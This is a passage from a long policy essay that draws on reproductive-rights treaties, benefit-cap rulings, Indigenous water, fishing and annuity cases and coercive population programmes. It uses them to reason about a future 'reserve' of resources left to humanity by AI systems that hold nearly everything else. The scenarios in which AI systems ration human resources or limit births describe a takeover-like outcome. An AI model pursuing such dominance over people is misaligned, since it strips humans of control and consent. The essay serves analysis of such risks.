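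Supporters of a limit might point to the word "responsibly". At a UN population conference in Bucharest in 1974, governments extended the right to "all couples and individuals", where Tehran had mentioned only parents and couples. They also said that people exercising it should consider the needs of their living and future children and their responsibilities towards the community. In a reserve with a fixed total, population growth would dilute each person's share, making those responsibilities heavier than usual. But the wording leaves the judgement to the parents. *The human right to family planning* emphasises that none of these instruments includes compulsion.

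In Cairo in 1994, 179 governments adopted a programme that, as quoted in UNFPA's *Application of Human Rights to Reproductive and Sexual Health*, repeated the Bucharest wording on the number and spacing of births and added their timing. The programme also encouraged governments to rely mainly on education and voluntary measures instead of incentives and disincentives. Bonds, tradable permits and taxes on third children all go against that advice, but it is a recommendation, and a government that ignores it breaks no treaty.

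### What counts as the means

CEDAW also gives people access to the "information, education and means" to exercise their right. "Means" is unlikely to include income, although someone arguing for a per-head share could say that parents cannot freely decide to have a third child if they cannot feed it. The committee's comments on the passage discuss contraception, sex education and family planning services. In the Cairo programme, governments similarly defined the aim of family planning partly as offering "a full range of safe and effective methods", in a passage that UNFPA quotes.

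Other UN bodies have treated access to these services as something a state owes its people. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 22* (2016) calls sexual and reproductive health an integral part of the right to health. According to *Health*, the Human Rights Committee criticised Hungary in 2002 for giving too little support to effective contraception, and linked this to the right to life.

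People who want children but cannot conceive have also had some success in court. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation violated their rights. But lifting a ban is easier than providing a service, and the ruling does not mean that states must pay for every method scientists invent. If artificial wombs made families of fifty possible, existing legal texts would give parents a weak claim to have the public supply the wombs.

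| Text | Freedom from interference | Access to means | Resources for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, article 16 (1948) | Implied | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Tehran (1968) | Parents decide number and spacing | Education and information | Not mentioned |
| Civil and Political Rights Covenant, article 23 (1966) | No compulsory family planning, on the Committee's reading | Under the right to life instead | Not mentioned |
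| European Convention, article 12 (1950) | Yes, subject to national laws | Not mentioned | No, according to the courts |
| CEDAW, article 16(1)(e) (1979) | Yes, equally for women and men | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Cairo (1994) | Yes, for couples and individuals | Yes | Not mentioned |

### Resources for each child

Courts in the United States and Britain have upheld rules that stopped welfare payments from growing with the family. In *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld Maryland's cap on welfare for families with children. The state calculated what each family needed, which rose with every child, but paid no family more than about $250 a month. By the state's own figures, Linda Williams and her eight children needed about $296.

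The Court upheld the cap by five votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that in social and economic matters a state's rule needs only a reasonable basis. He found one in Maryland's aims of encouraging work and not treating families on welfare better than families living on low wages. The parents said that their youngest children got nothing. Stewart thought it more realistic to say that everyone in the family got less because it had more members, which is dilution within a household. If Williams had had a ninth child, each person's share would have fallen from about $28 to $25. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought it arbitrary to separate large families from small ones when their children were equally needy.

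Britain's two-child limit raised the issue more directly, and the UK Supreme Court considered it in *R (on the application of SC, CB and 8 children)* (2021). The limit restricted the per-child amount in child tax credit to two children, with exceptions that included some multiple births and children conceived without consent. It never applied to Child Benefit, a separate payment (Contact, 2026), and it barely changed how many children people had. Two mothers and eight of their children argued that the limit breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

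All seven judges rejected the claim. Lord Reed, who wrote the judgment, found that the limit was not intended to affect women's reproductive choices and had not affected those of the two mothers. Their Article 12 argument also failed, because neither planned to marry or have a family with the father of her youngest child. Even if they had, the article would not oblige the state to provide the "material means" to found a family. Scottish Legal News quotes him as relying on earlier rulings for this point.

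The discrimination claim got further because the limit affected more women than men and treated children in large families differently from children in small ones, so the government had to justify it. Lord Reed accepted that saving public money and limiting how far parents on benefits could count on more income when they had another child were legitimate aims. Parliament had weighed these aims against the harm to children. He thought legal reasoning could not answer whether it had made the right choice, which was a question of "intense political controversy".

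In *SC and 3 Children v The Secretary of State* (2021), the UK Supreme Court also rejected a comparison between children and adults. Lord Reed explains that the person entitled to child tax credit is the adult responsible for the child. The parents receive the money as a lump sum, and no part belongs to a particular child. If every human owned a share of a reserve from birth, withholding a third child's share would take something from the child, and neither this reasoning nor Stewart's would apply.

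The ruling is also weak support for using a benefit limit to control population. The Court found that the two-child limit was not meant to reduce births, and accepted it as a way to save money. A government that openly adopted the same rule to reduce births would find it harder to justify under article 8, which protects private and family life. Lord Reed also deferred to an elected Parliament that could reverse the policy. Judges would have less reason to defer to AI systems, or to the companies running them, if these decided what the residents of a reserve received.

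The *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Act 2026* (2026) became law on 18 March 2026 and ended the two-child limit from 6 April. The government's announcement, *Two-child limit scrapped*, estimated that this would lift 450,000 children out of poverty in the last year of the Parliament. It also said that nearly half of the affected households had not been receiving Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, when any of their children were born. Those parents could hardly have taken the limit into account when deciding to have a child, which weakens the argument that the rule held people responsible for their choices. Valerie Vaz MP's *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Bill* (2026) gives the average gain as £5,310 a year for 560,000 families. An overall cap on benefits remains, and Local Government Lawyer notes that challenges to it failed in 2015 and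 2019.

Parents therefore have no general right to more money for each child, but children have claims of their own. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), everyone has a right to an adequate standard of living, which governments must work towards with the resources available to them. The Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) makes parents primarily responsible for a child's living conditions and requires the state to help them within its means. In the SC case, the judges declined to decide whether Britain had breached this convention, because Parliament had not made it part of British law.

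If each person in a reserve receives 10 units and needs 4 to live, these treaties give a new child a good claim to 4 units, and perhaps somewhat more because an adequate life requires more than survival, but not to 10. The reserve's total could therefore stay fixed without violating the treaties until population growth brought each person's share close to the minimum. People would then need more resources, but the treaties impose duties on states, so an AI system or a company that held the rest of the world's resources would have no direct duty under them to enlarge the reserve.

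### Excluding parents from public office

A government can also discourage births without reducing anyone's income. In *Javed v. State of Haryana* (2003), the Supreme Court of India considered a 1994 state law that barred people with more than two living children from serving on or heading village councils. The law did not disqualify parents because of children born in its first year.

The Court upheld the rule. It reasoned that the right to stand for office comes from legislation, not from the constitution's list of fundamental rights, so a legislature may attach conditions to it. The two-child condition served India's national policy of slowing population growth. The judges answered a Muslim objection based on religious freedom by saying that a religion may permit many children without requiring them. They also doubted that women were so powerless that their husbands could force them to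 have a third child. That assumption is a weak basis for a rule under which a woman loses her office even if the decision was not hers.

The ruling fits the treaties only if losing the chance to serve on a council does not amount to compulsion. In a reserve, a similar rule would also weaken the consent on which a fair limit depends, because it would exclude the parents of large families from the bodies that decide how to treat such families.

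Haryana dropped its rule within a few years. Andhra Pradesh repealed its own in November 2024, and neighbouring Telangana followed in 2025. Sympathy for parents was no longer the only motive. The rules had been made to discourage births, but by then fertility in southern India had fallen below replacement. A month before his state's repeal, Andhra Pradesh's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, had said he was considering allowing only people with more than two children to stand for election.

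### When preventing births is genocide

Article II(d) of the 1948 Genocide Convention includes "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group" among the acts that can amount to genocide. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, in its 1998 *Akayesu* judgment, gave sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage as examples.

Preventing births is genocide only if the people responsible intend to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. "As such" means that they target people because they belong to the group. Courts have required the intended destruction to be physical or biological, and any targeted part of the group to be substantial. Few perpetrators announce their purpose, so judges usually infer it from conduct. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice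 held that a pattern of conduct proves the intent only if it could point to nothing else.

This makes it hard to apply article II(d) to a limit that holds numbers steady. Suppose a reserve of 1,000 units caps its population at 208 people to keep a safety margin. The cap prevents births, perhaps many, but the group survives at its present size, and the reserve's managers have an obvious reason for the cap other than destroying the group. A permanent one-child limit on a single people would look very different, because if nobody emigrated or lived longer, a people of 100 million would shrink to about 3 million after five generations, and whoever imposed the limit would know that.

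A uniform limit on births could still destroy a small group without anyone intending it. Under a universal limit of two children per couple, the Amish, who keep about 85 per cent of their children in the church, would shrink by about 15 per cent each generation, to about a fifth of their original number after ten. Most courts and scholars hold that genocide requires a purpose to destroy the group, and that foreseeing the result is not enough. The Amish would have a serious complaint about religious freedom, but probably not a case under the Genocide Convention unless someone had chosen the limit to destroy them.

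The hardest recent dispute concerns the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region. In December 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London with no legal authority, concluded that China had committed genocide there, but only through measures to prevent births. China denies this. The UN's human rights office reported in 2022 that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity, but did not call it genocide. Enforced sterilisation can be a crime against humanity when it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, even if nobody intends to destroy a group.

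The Genocide Convention would be hard to apply if AI systems limited the whole human population. Humanity is not a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, although a plan to let humanity die out would destroy every such group. The Convention also provides for punishing persons, whether rulers, officials or private individuals, so a court could try the people who directed the AI systems but probably not the systems themselves. Rather than rely on article II(d), humans negotiating a reserve would do better to have the agreement bar anyone outside it from limiting births within it.

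## What happened when reserved shares met growing peoples

Human rights law gives people a claim to a minimum, but it does not settle how large a people's share should be or how that share should change as their population grows. Governments in the United States and Canada had to decide both questions when they took Indigenous peoples' land and promised them water, fish or money. Some of these promises are more than 170 years old, and the number of people relying on one of them has grown about twentyfold.

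### Water

In 1888, the Gros Ventre and Assiniboine peoples of Montana gave up most of their territory and kept the Fort Belknap reservation, 600,000 acres beside the Milk River. The agreement did not mention water. Settlers then diverted the river upstream, and the federal government sued them on the tribes' behalf. The settlers replied that they had acquired their land lawfully, had built schools and churches, and would have to abandon their homes without the water. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the tribes. Much of the reservation was useless without irrigation, and the judges did not believe that the tribes had accepted a smaller territory and also given up the water that made it livable. They held that courts should read ambiguous agreements with tribes from the tribes' standpoint.

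Tribes keep this right even if they leave the water unused, but under Arizona's ordinary law, anyone who stops using water for five years in a row loses the right to it. A tribe can therefore grow slowly for a century and then claim water that other people have long been using.

The judges in *Winters* did not say how much water a growing tribe could claim. The question came up again when the federal government claimed Colorado River water for five reservations, in the case decided as *Arizona v. California* (1963). Arizona wanted to limit the tribes to their "reasonably foreseeable needs", which the U.S. Supreme Court took to mean a measure based on the number of Indians. The Court rejected this measure because the future number "can only be guessed", and instead reserved enough water to irrigate all the land that the tribes could practicably farm. This came to about a million acre-feet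 a year for some 135,000 acres (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). The Court's 1979 supplemental decree allowed adjustments if the reservations' boundaries changed, but still measured the water rights by irrigable acres.

The award was a generous fixed total. The five reservations had only a few thousand tribal members, but the water could have supplied the homes of four million people, since a quarter of an acre-foot a year is plenty for one person's household use. Arizona, the stronger party, asked for an award based on headcount because the tribes were small. AI systems dealing with a small human population would have the same reason to prefer a per-head share.

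Forty years later, in *In re the General Adjudication of All Rights to Use Water* (2001), a case about the Gila River, the Arizona Supreme Court objected that the irrigation measure favoured tribes on flat land near rivers over tribes in the mountains. A New Mexico court had denied reserved water to the Mescalero Apache because they could not show that irrigating their steep land would pay. The measure also looked dated, because a tribe that wanted water had to present itself as a community of farmers, though the share of Americans who lived and worked on farms had fallen from more than 40 per cent in 1880 to fewer than 5 per cent by 2001. The judges also thought the measure might give some tribes more water than they needed.

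The Arizona Supreme Court held that a reservation is meant to be a permanent homeland. Lower courts should therefore consider a tribe's history, culture, land, economy, past water use, and present and projected population when deciding how much water to reserve for it. The court accepted that the federal Supreme Court had ruled out a measure based solely on the number of Indians. But it thought that judges couldn't determine a tribe's "minimal need" without asking how many people would use the water. It said it wished it could offer a simple rule but was unable to.

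The ruling left room to argue about how much a homeland requires. The Arizona General Stream Adjudication Bulletin describes a 2002 motion, opposed by the state's side, that asked the court to clarify that it meant more than "mere Tribal survival". The Gila River Indian Community could have tested the new standard, but it settled instead (Kinsey 2023, *All Homelands Need Agua Caliente*). The settlement again set a fixed total, 653,500 acre-feet a year, and the Arizona Supreme Court upheld its approval. In 2023, the Navajo Nation was still arguing its claim before a court-appointed special master.

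Counting people case by case is slow, and a court that relies on a population forecast usually fixes the amount once. If the tribe outgrows the forecast, it is left with too small a share. Negotiators who sized humanity's reserve for a projected peak population would expose humans to the same risk, unless they agreed to correct the figure later.

### Fish

In treaties signed in 1854 and 1855, tribes in what is now western Washington State ceded most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places in common with the settlers. Native Americans then made up about three quarters of the area's 10,000 or so people. By 1980, they were less than 2 per cent of the state's population. The state maintained that the treaties gave tribal members only the same chance to fish as everyone else. In 1979, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing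 Vessel Assn* that the tribes had a right to a share of each run of salmon and similar fish. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Washington*, that share can be up to half of the harvest, but no more than the tribes need for "a moderate living". The Court gave the example of a tribe that had dwindled to a few members, who could hardly need half of a run. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting in part, denied that the treaties guaranteed any set percentage.

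The majority's rule works like a per-head share capped at half of each run. But the tribes gained most from the judges' refusal to divide the fish among all residents. Under equal division, the tribes' portion would have fallen from about three quarters to less than 2 per cent, mainly because so many other people arrived. If humans agreed to equal shares for every human and every digital mind, their portion would shrink in the same way if digital minds came to far outnumber them.

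The moderate-living limit would be much harsher on a human reserve than it has been on the tribes. If a moderate living took 10 kilowatts, 8.2 billion people would need about 8 × 10¹³ watts, or one five-trillionth of the Sun's output. AI systems that had promised humanity a star could use the limit to keep nearly all of the star, and hand over more only as people were born. That seems reasonable if humans have a share because they need it, but it is much harder to defend if they have one because the resources were theirs first.

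Half of a salmon run also provides fewer fish when the run shrinks. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Washington State had broken the treaties by maintaining road culverts that kept salmon from their spawning grounds. The US Supreme Court split evenly on the state's appeal in 2018, which left the ruling in place. A people entitled to a percentage of a resource therefore needs some say over how others treat the entire resource.

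Members of the tribes also gained unequally. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, reports that in 1982 the owners of 30 large purse-seine boats took salmon worth $6.6 million, just under a third of the value of the treaty catch. One of the 20 tribes took about 40 per cent. Some tribes could intercept the salmon before the fish reached others, and tribal members with small boats complained that the large ones left them little. Humanity could likewise receive a generous reserve while many people got almost none of it.

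### Money

In 1850, the Anishinaabe peoples north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded more than 100,000 square kilometres to the British Crown in the two Robinson Treaties. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), Justice Mahmud Jamal explains that the Crown's negotiator, William Robinson, had too little money to offer the $10 per person a year that the Crown paid under other treaties. Robinson gave the Huron group, then 1,422 people, £600 a year, or about $1.70 each. The Superior group, 1,240 people, received £500. Chief Shingwaukonse asked for $10 per person, and Robinson refused.

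Robinson promised increases instead. If the land ever produced enough to raise the payments without loss, the Crown would raise them to at most £1 (then about $4) per person a year, or whatever further sum the Queen might be "graciously pleased to order". If a group's numbers fell below two thirds of their 1850 level, its payment would shrink in proportion.

The treaties therefore set a fixed total that would fall if a group lost enough people but would not automatically rise with births. The threshold was also badly drafted. If the Huron group had shrunk from 948 members to 947, its payment would have dropped by a third, from £600 to about £400, because it would then have been set in proportion to the group's original numbers. Both groups grew instead. By 2017, according to evidence at trial, they numbered 29,926 and 13,546 people.

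The Crown raised the payment to $4 per person in 1875 and never raised it again. The table compares that payment with the original total and with what Shingwaukonse asked for.

| Rule for the Huron group | Total in 1850 | Each in 1850 | Total in 2017 | Each in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of £600 | $2,400 | $1.69 | $2,400 | $0.08 |
| $4 a head | $5,688 | $4 | $119,704 | $4 |
| $10 a head | $14,220 | $10 | $299,260 | $10 |

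Since 1875, the Anishinaabe's share has been set per person, so population growth has not reduced what each person receives. They still receive next to nothing, because prices rose and the wealth from their former land went to others. Even at $10 per person, the whole group would receive less than $300,000 a year. Over 170 years, whether the amount per person kept pace with the surrounding wealth mattered far more than whether the share grew with births. A citizen's dividend fixed in dollars could fall behind in the same way if AI made the economy thousands of times larger.

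By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, neither Canada nor Ontario disputed that it had broken the promise. The trial judge had read the £1 ceiling as limiting only what individuals could receive, not the amount for the group. The Supreme Court disagreed and treated it as a "soft cap" on the whole payment. The Crown must raise the annuity to $4 a head when the land's revenues allow. Above that level, the Court declared, the Crown must consider "from time to time" whether it can pay more, and courts can review its decision.

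The Huron group had already settled its past claims for C$10 billion, about C$334,000 for each of its 29,926 members. The Superior group was claiming C$126 billion. The judges told the Crown to negotiate with the Superior group and, if the talks failed, to set an amount within six months. Courts could review that amount.

The treaties left payment increases largely to the Crown's judgement and set no review date or formula. The Crown could afford to pay more, but for almost 150 years it did not. The legal scholar Nigel Bankes quotes Justice Jamal's conclusion that the Crown has "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'". If humans accept a reserve that can grow at the AI systems' discretion, they should at least insist on scheduled reviews and on someone who can overrule the result.

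### Land

Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the United States also divided many reservations into private parcels for individual Native Americans, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others. It sold much of the remaining land to settlers as "surplus". The Native American population was then close to its lowest point. Census takers counted about 237,000 people in 1900, compared with 3.7 million in 2020 (not including those who also reported another race). Because the government allotted land per person when the population was so small, it treated land that later generations would need as spare. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

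The government held the parcels in trust, which made them hard to sell or divide, so when an owner died, the heirs usually became joint owners. The number of owners per parcel grows this way even if the population doesn't. Suppose every couple has two children, and each child inherits half of each parent's land. After one generation, every parcel has two owners, and every person owns half of two parcels. After five generations, a parcel has 32 owners, and after ten it has 1,024. Each person still has as much land in total as their ancestors did, but in shares too small and scattered to use.

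In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract on a reservation in the Dakotas that had 439 owners and earned $1,080 a year in rent. The largest owner received $82.85 a year, a third of the owners received less than five cents, and the government spent about $17,560 a year administering the tract. Congress had tried to solve the problem by passing the smallest shares to the tribe when their owners died, but the Court struck the law down because it took property without compensation. In the decade to 2022, the government spent about $1.7 billion buying such shares from willing sellers.

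Fragmentation is a different problem from dilution, and a reserve could have either or both. If people inherited pieces of particular stars, thousands of owners might eventually have to agree before anyone could use one. Goldstein and Salib have a similar fear when they object to dividing space into tiny holdings. Managers could avoid this by keeping the resources together and giving each person a claim on the income. Most tribes that kept their land in common did not face fragmentation.

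### Emission rights and the choice of a base year

Climate policy raises the same question between countries. In 1991, the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. A country's allowance would then depend on its population. But the total is limited, so if allowances were updated as populations changed, a country that grew would take emission rights from the others. The philosopher Dale Jamieson suggested using each country's 1990 population instead, so that later growth would bring no extra rights.

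Peter Singer, in *One World* (2002), understood the case for a fixed headcount but thought it unfair to countries whose young populations were bound to grow. He suggested using the United Nations' projections for 2050. Nigeria's population grew from about 95 million in 1990 to 233 million in 2024, while Japan's was about 124 million in both years. If both countries had received equal rights per head based on their 1990 populations, each Nigerian would now have about two fifths as much as each Japanese person. If a Nigerian moved to Japan, their allowance would also stay with Nigeria.

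A projection can be wrong too. In 2017, the UN expected 411 million Nigerians in 2050, and in 2024 it expected about 359 million. Nigeria would have gained more from an agreement based on the earlier figure than from one based on the later figure. Every country would have a reason to argue for the year or forecast that made its share largest.

Governments have never adopted any of these rules, so nobody knows how one would work. The debate does show that humans could set the size of the reserve separately from how they divide it. They could agree with the AI systems on a total based on a projected peak population, then divide it each year among everyone alive. No country could gain at the AI systems' expense by growing, and no child would receive less because of their country's population in some earlier year. But countries that had stopped growing would still lose part of their share to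 those still growing, which was Rawls's objection to transfers without an end point.

### Courts that could bind the stronger side

Tribes won the water and fishing cases because judges could order the stronger side's officials to give way, and the officials mostly complied. In *Winters*, the federal government itself went to court against the settlers. Tribes had little protection when judges declined to intervene. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could override an 1867 treaty and break up a reservation of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache without the consent of three quarters of the adult men, which the treaty required. Humans dealing with AI systems that held 99.99 per cent of resources would be in much the same position as the tribes, unless humans kept control of the courts and of whoever enforced the rulings.

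Remedies were also slow. The Anishinaabe waited 149 years after the last increase for the ruling of 2024, and by then many of the people the Crown had underpaid were dead. Tribal members could at least earn wages, own property and eventually vote outside their reservations, so a shrinking share did not always leave them destitute. People in a reserve would have less to fall back on while they waited if their labour earned little.

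The tribes in these cases had also ceded land, and judges could treat the water, fish and annuities as part of the terms of that exchange. This made it harder for the other side to present these benefits as charity. Humans could make the same argument only if they gave up resources or power in exchange for the reserve and could later prove what the AI systems, or the people directing them, had promised.

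## What coercive population programmes did

The disputes over water, fish and annuities were about the size of a people's share, but some governments have instead tried to limit the number of people sharing. China, India, Peru and Denmark all ran programmes that prevented births without the free consent of many of the people affected. Each government thought that its population, or one it supported, was growing too fast for it to provide for.

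### China's one-child policy

China was limiting births by force almost a decade before the one-child policy. In the early 1970s, the "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign required couples to marry later, wait longer between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes local officials who recorded women's menstrual cycles and pressed those who became pregnant without permission to have abortions. Fertility fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to about 2.8 in 1979.

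China's leaders wanted fertility to fall further, and a missile scientist named Song Jian gave them a reason. According to *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018), Song calculated that China's population, then about a billion, would reach 4.3 billion by 2080 if women went on having three children each. His group put the country's ideal population at 700 million or less, which would require a fertility rate close to one. His arithmetic was sound, but he assumed that fertility would stay constant for a century when it had just halved in ten years. In September 1980, the Communist Party asked couples to have only one child. The policy's designers described it as an emergency measure for about 30 years.

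China's one-child policy exempted most ethnic minorities, and from 1984 it allowed many rural couples a second child if their first was a girl. Under the local rules of the late 1990s, almost two thirds of the population could have only one child. The exemptions for minorities led more members of the Han majority to marry into them, and more mixed couples to register their children as minority members.

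China's enforcement was harshest in 1983, when doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations and fitted 17.8 million intrauterine contraceptive devices. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) puts the typical fine for an unauthorised birth at two to seven years' income. From 1991, under the "one-vote veto", local officials who missed their birth targets could not be promoted, however well they did at everything else.

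Many parents wanted a son, and some aborted or neglected daughters to get one. *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (2018) reports that the number of boys born for every 100 girls rose from 106 in 1978 to 120 in 2000. The normal figure is about 105. The one-child policy was probably not the only cause. Farming passed from collectives to families in the same years, which may have made sons more valuable.

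According to Asia Pacific Curriculum's *China's One-Child Policy*, the main claim of the policy's defenders is that China could not have lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty without controlling its population. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) cites studies finding that only children received more schooling and that women with fewer children moved into better jobs. The policy also had admirers abroad, and in 1983, the worst year for forced operations in China, the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to China's family planning minister and Indira Gandhi.

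### How many births China prevented

Chinese officials say that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. The figure comes from a government study in the late 1990s, which extended the trend in China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 in a straight line to 1998. The line reached 28 births per thousand people, well above the actual rate. Adding up the gap for each year gave 338 million births. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with births that the earlier campaign had prevented.

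Whyte and his co-authors call the claim "entirely bogus". They looked at 16 countries that had birth rates like China's in 1970 and no compulsory programme. By 1998, the average rate had fallen to 22 per thousand. They also think China's economic boom would have lowered its birth rate faster than in those countries.

Goodkind replied that the critics had never worked out what their own comparison implied. He projected China's population forward from 1970 as if its fertility had followed that of other countries.

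| Comparison | Period | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 1950–1970 birth rates (official) | 1970–1998 | 338 million births |
| Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy | 1970–2015 | 360 million people |
| The critics' 16 countries | 1970–2015 | 520 million people |
| The same 16 countries, one-child policy only | 1980–2015 | 400 million people |

On the third estimate, China would have had 1.87 billion people in 2015 instead of 1.35 billion. If its total resources were fixed, each person's share would have been 28 per cent smaller.

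Wang and colleagues repeated Goodkind's calculation and found that his last figure is right only if, without the one-child policy, fertility would have jumped from 2.8 children per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980, which they call absurd. The realistic alternative to a one-child limit was to keep the old limits of two or three. Wang and colleagues also point to Thailand, where fertility followed nearly the same path as China's without coercion. Goodkind's best counterargument is that Thailand was more than three times as rich as China when its fertility reached 1.5, so China reached that level unusually early for its income.

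Zhang (2017), in *The Evolution of China's One-Child Policy and Its Effects on Family Outcomes*, explains why it is hard to tell how much the policy lowered fertility. Fertility had already dropped sharply before the policy began, and market reforms that would also tend to lower it started at almost the same time. One way around this is to compare Han women with women from minorities exempt from the policy. *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that researchers using this method attributed 38 per cent of the fertility decline to the policy. That may be too low if minority women followed their Han neighbours in having fewer children, as they seem to have done in the 1970s.

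Compulsion since 1970 has probably made China's population some hundreds of millions smaller, mostly because of the campaign before the one-child policy and that campaign's effects on later generations. The claim that the one-child policy alone did this is weak.

### Why the limit lasted so long, and what followed

By the late 1990s, Chinese women were having fewer than 1.5 children each, but the government kept using an estimate of 1.8. Parents hid unauthorised births to avoid fines, so when censuses found very few babies, most experts assumed that others had gone unrecorded. The demographer Guo Zhigang argued in 2004 that the low figures were right, but few of his peers agreed. Guo and colleagues report a later estimate that this mistake delayed relaxation of the birth limit by more than ten years. The family planning commission also had a reason to keep the limit, since ending it would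 remove much of the commission's purpose.

Officials feared that relaxing the limit would cause a surge in births. One forecast had births peaking at almost 50 million a year if every couple could have two children from 2012. The government allowed every couple two children in 2016, and births reached about 18 million before falling again. It allowed three in 2021, and in 2025 began paying parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. Births that year were below 8 million. Raising the limit did not restore births because people who grew up without siblings tend to want small families and raising a child in China is expensive.

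### India's sterilisation drive

In June 1975, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, pushed sterilisation as a way to cut poverty. In April 1976 the government announced a population policy, arguing that India could not wait for education and economic growth to lower birth rates. The minister who introduced it had said publicly two years earlier that development was the best contraceptive.

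Indian state governments set sterilisation quotas for teachers, police and clerks, some of whom lost pay if they failed to bring in enough people. In many places, officials asked for a sterilisation certificate before granting a loan, a licence or a plot of land. Police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors sterilised about 8.3 million people in the year to March 1977, three times as many as the year before. Roughly three quarters were men, because a vasectomy is quicker and simpler than the operation on women. The Shah Commission, the official inquiry into the emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and found that doctors had sterilised hundreds of unmarried people.

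In March 1977, voters removed Gandhi's Congress party from national power for the first time since independence. It lost every seat in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two northern states where the drive had been severe, and both Gandhis lost their own seats. Sterilisations fell below one million the following year. The birth rate stayed between 33 and 34 per thousand until 1984, so the drive had little lasting effect on births. Many of the men sterilised probably already had as many children as they wanted. Later governments avoided pressuring men, and by the mid-1980s women made up more than four fifths of those sterilised.

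The emergency government also froze each state's number of seats in parliament on the basis of the 1971 census, so that states that slowed their population growth would not lose power to those that did not. Later governments kept the freeze for decades. The freeze gave states a reason to support family planning without requiring anyone to be sterilised.

### Peru's sterilisations under Fujimori

President Alberto Fujimori presented Peru's programme as a gain for women. Peru had legalised sterilisation as a contraceptive method in 1995, despite the Catholic Church's opposition, and he argued that poor women should have the choices rich women already had. Infostart's *Fizetnie kell Perunak egy nő halála miatt* (2026) gives the programme's aims as fewer births and economic development.

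Between 1996 and 2000, Peru's programme carried out more than 314,000 sterilisations of women and 24,000 of men, according to Infobae's *Corte IDH condena a Perú por la esterilización forzada* (2026). Health workers received incentives for recruiting women, and many used threats or false medical warnings. They mainly approached rural and Indigenous women with little schooling. In the northern region of Piura, the health ministry asked 97 doctors to perform 250 operations in four days with one operating theatre, and they refused.

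Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three, went to a health post in Peru in 1997 for dental treatment. Staff pressed her into a sterilisation, although the post lacked the equipment and drugs to deal with complications. She had a severe allergic reaction and died 19 days later. On 5 March 2026, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Peru responsible in its first ruling on these sterilisations. It found that they were part of a policy directed from the highest levels of the state, and that Ramos had signed her consent under pressure and without proper information. AP's *Human rights court orders Peru to pay compensation* (2026) reports that Peru must pay her family about $340,000.

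Peruvian courts have convicted nobody in charge of the programme. A court annulled the indictment against Fujimori in August 2024, and he died the next month. In the autumn of 2026, prosecutors closed the investigation of other officials because too much time had passed. CEJIL's *Más de 4.000 víctimas impugnarán decisión de Fiscalía de archivar investigación* (2026) says that more than 4,000 victims will challenge the closure, relying partly on the ruling in the Ramos case.

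The programme could have changed Peru's population only slightly. If every sterilised woman would otherwise have had one more child, it prevented about 314,000 births, roughly half the country's annual births at the time. Fertility had been falling for decades before the programme and kept falling afterwards.

### Denmark's coils in Greenland

Greenland is the closest case to a human reserve, because a much stronger power limited the growth of a small people whom it also supported. In 1953 Greenland went from being a Danish colony to being part of the kingdom. Denmark paid for new housing, schools and hospitals, and better health care kept more children alive. By the mid-1960s, Greenlandic women were having about seven children each. Each birth added to Denmark's costs, much as each birth under a per-head share would add to the costs of the other holders.

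Danish doctors then began fitting coils in large numbers. Officials presented this as modern family planning for a society with many young and unmarried mothers. Some women wanted contraception, but others never agreed to a coil or did not know they had been given one. Schoolgirls as young as 12 received coils without their parents' knowledge. SOL's *Uma prática que durou décadas* (2026) reports that many found out only years later, when they had pain or other health problems. Some became permanently infertile.

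El Español's *Dinamarca indemnizará a miles de mujeres de Groenlandia por implantarles anticonceptivos* (2026) reports that about 4,500 women and girls were implanted with contraceptives between 1960 and 1991, a figure that the Danish broadcaster DR brought to light. SOL gives a figure of nearly 4,000, from an official inquiry that reported in 2025. Either number is close to half of the roughly 9,000 women of childbearing age in Greenland around 1970, and no other programme described here reached so large a share of a population. Births more than halved within a decade, though some of that fall would have happened anyway as incomes and schooling rose.

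Denmark did not need the reduction. It had almost five million people and Greenland fewer than 50,000, so even if Greenland's population had doubled, Denmark would have had to support about 1 per cent more people.

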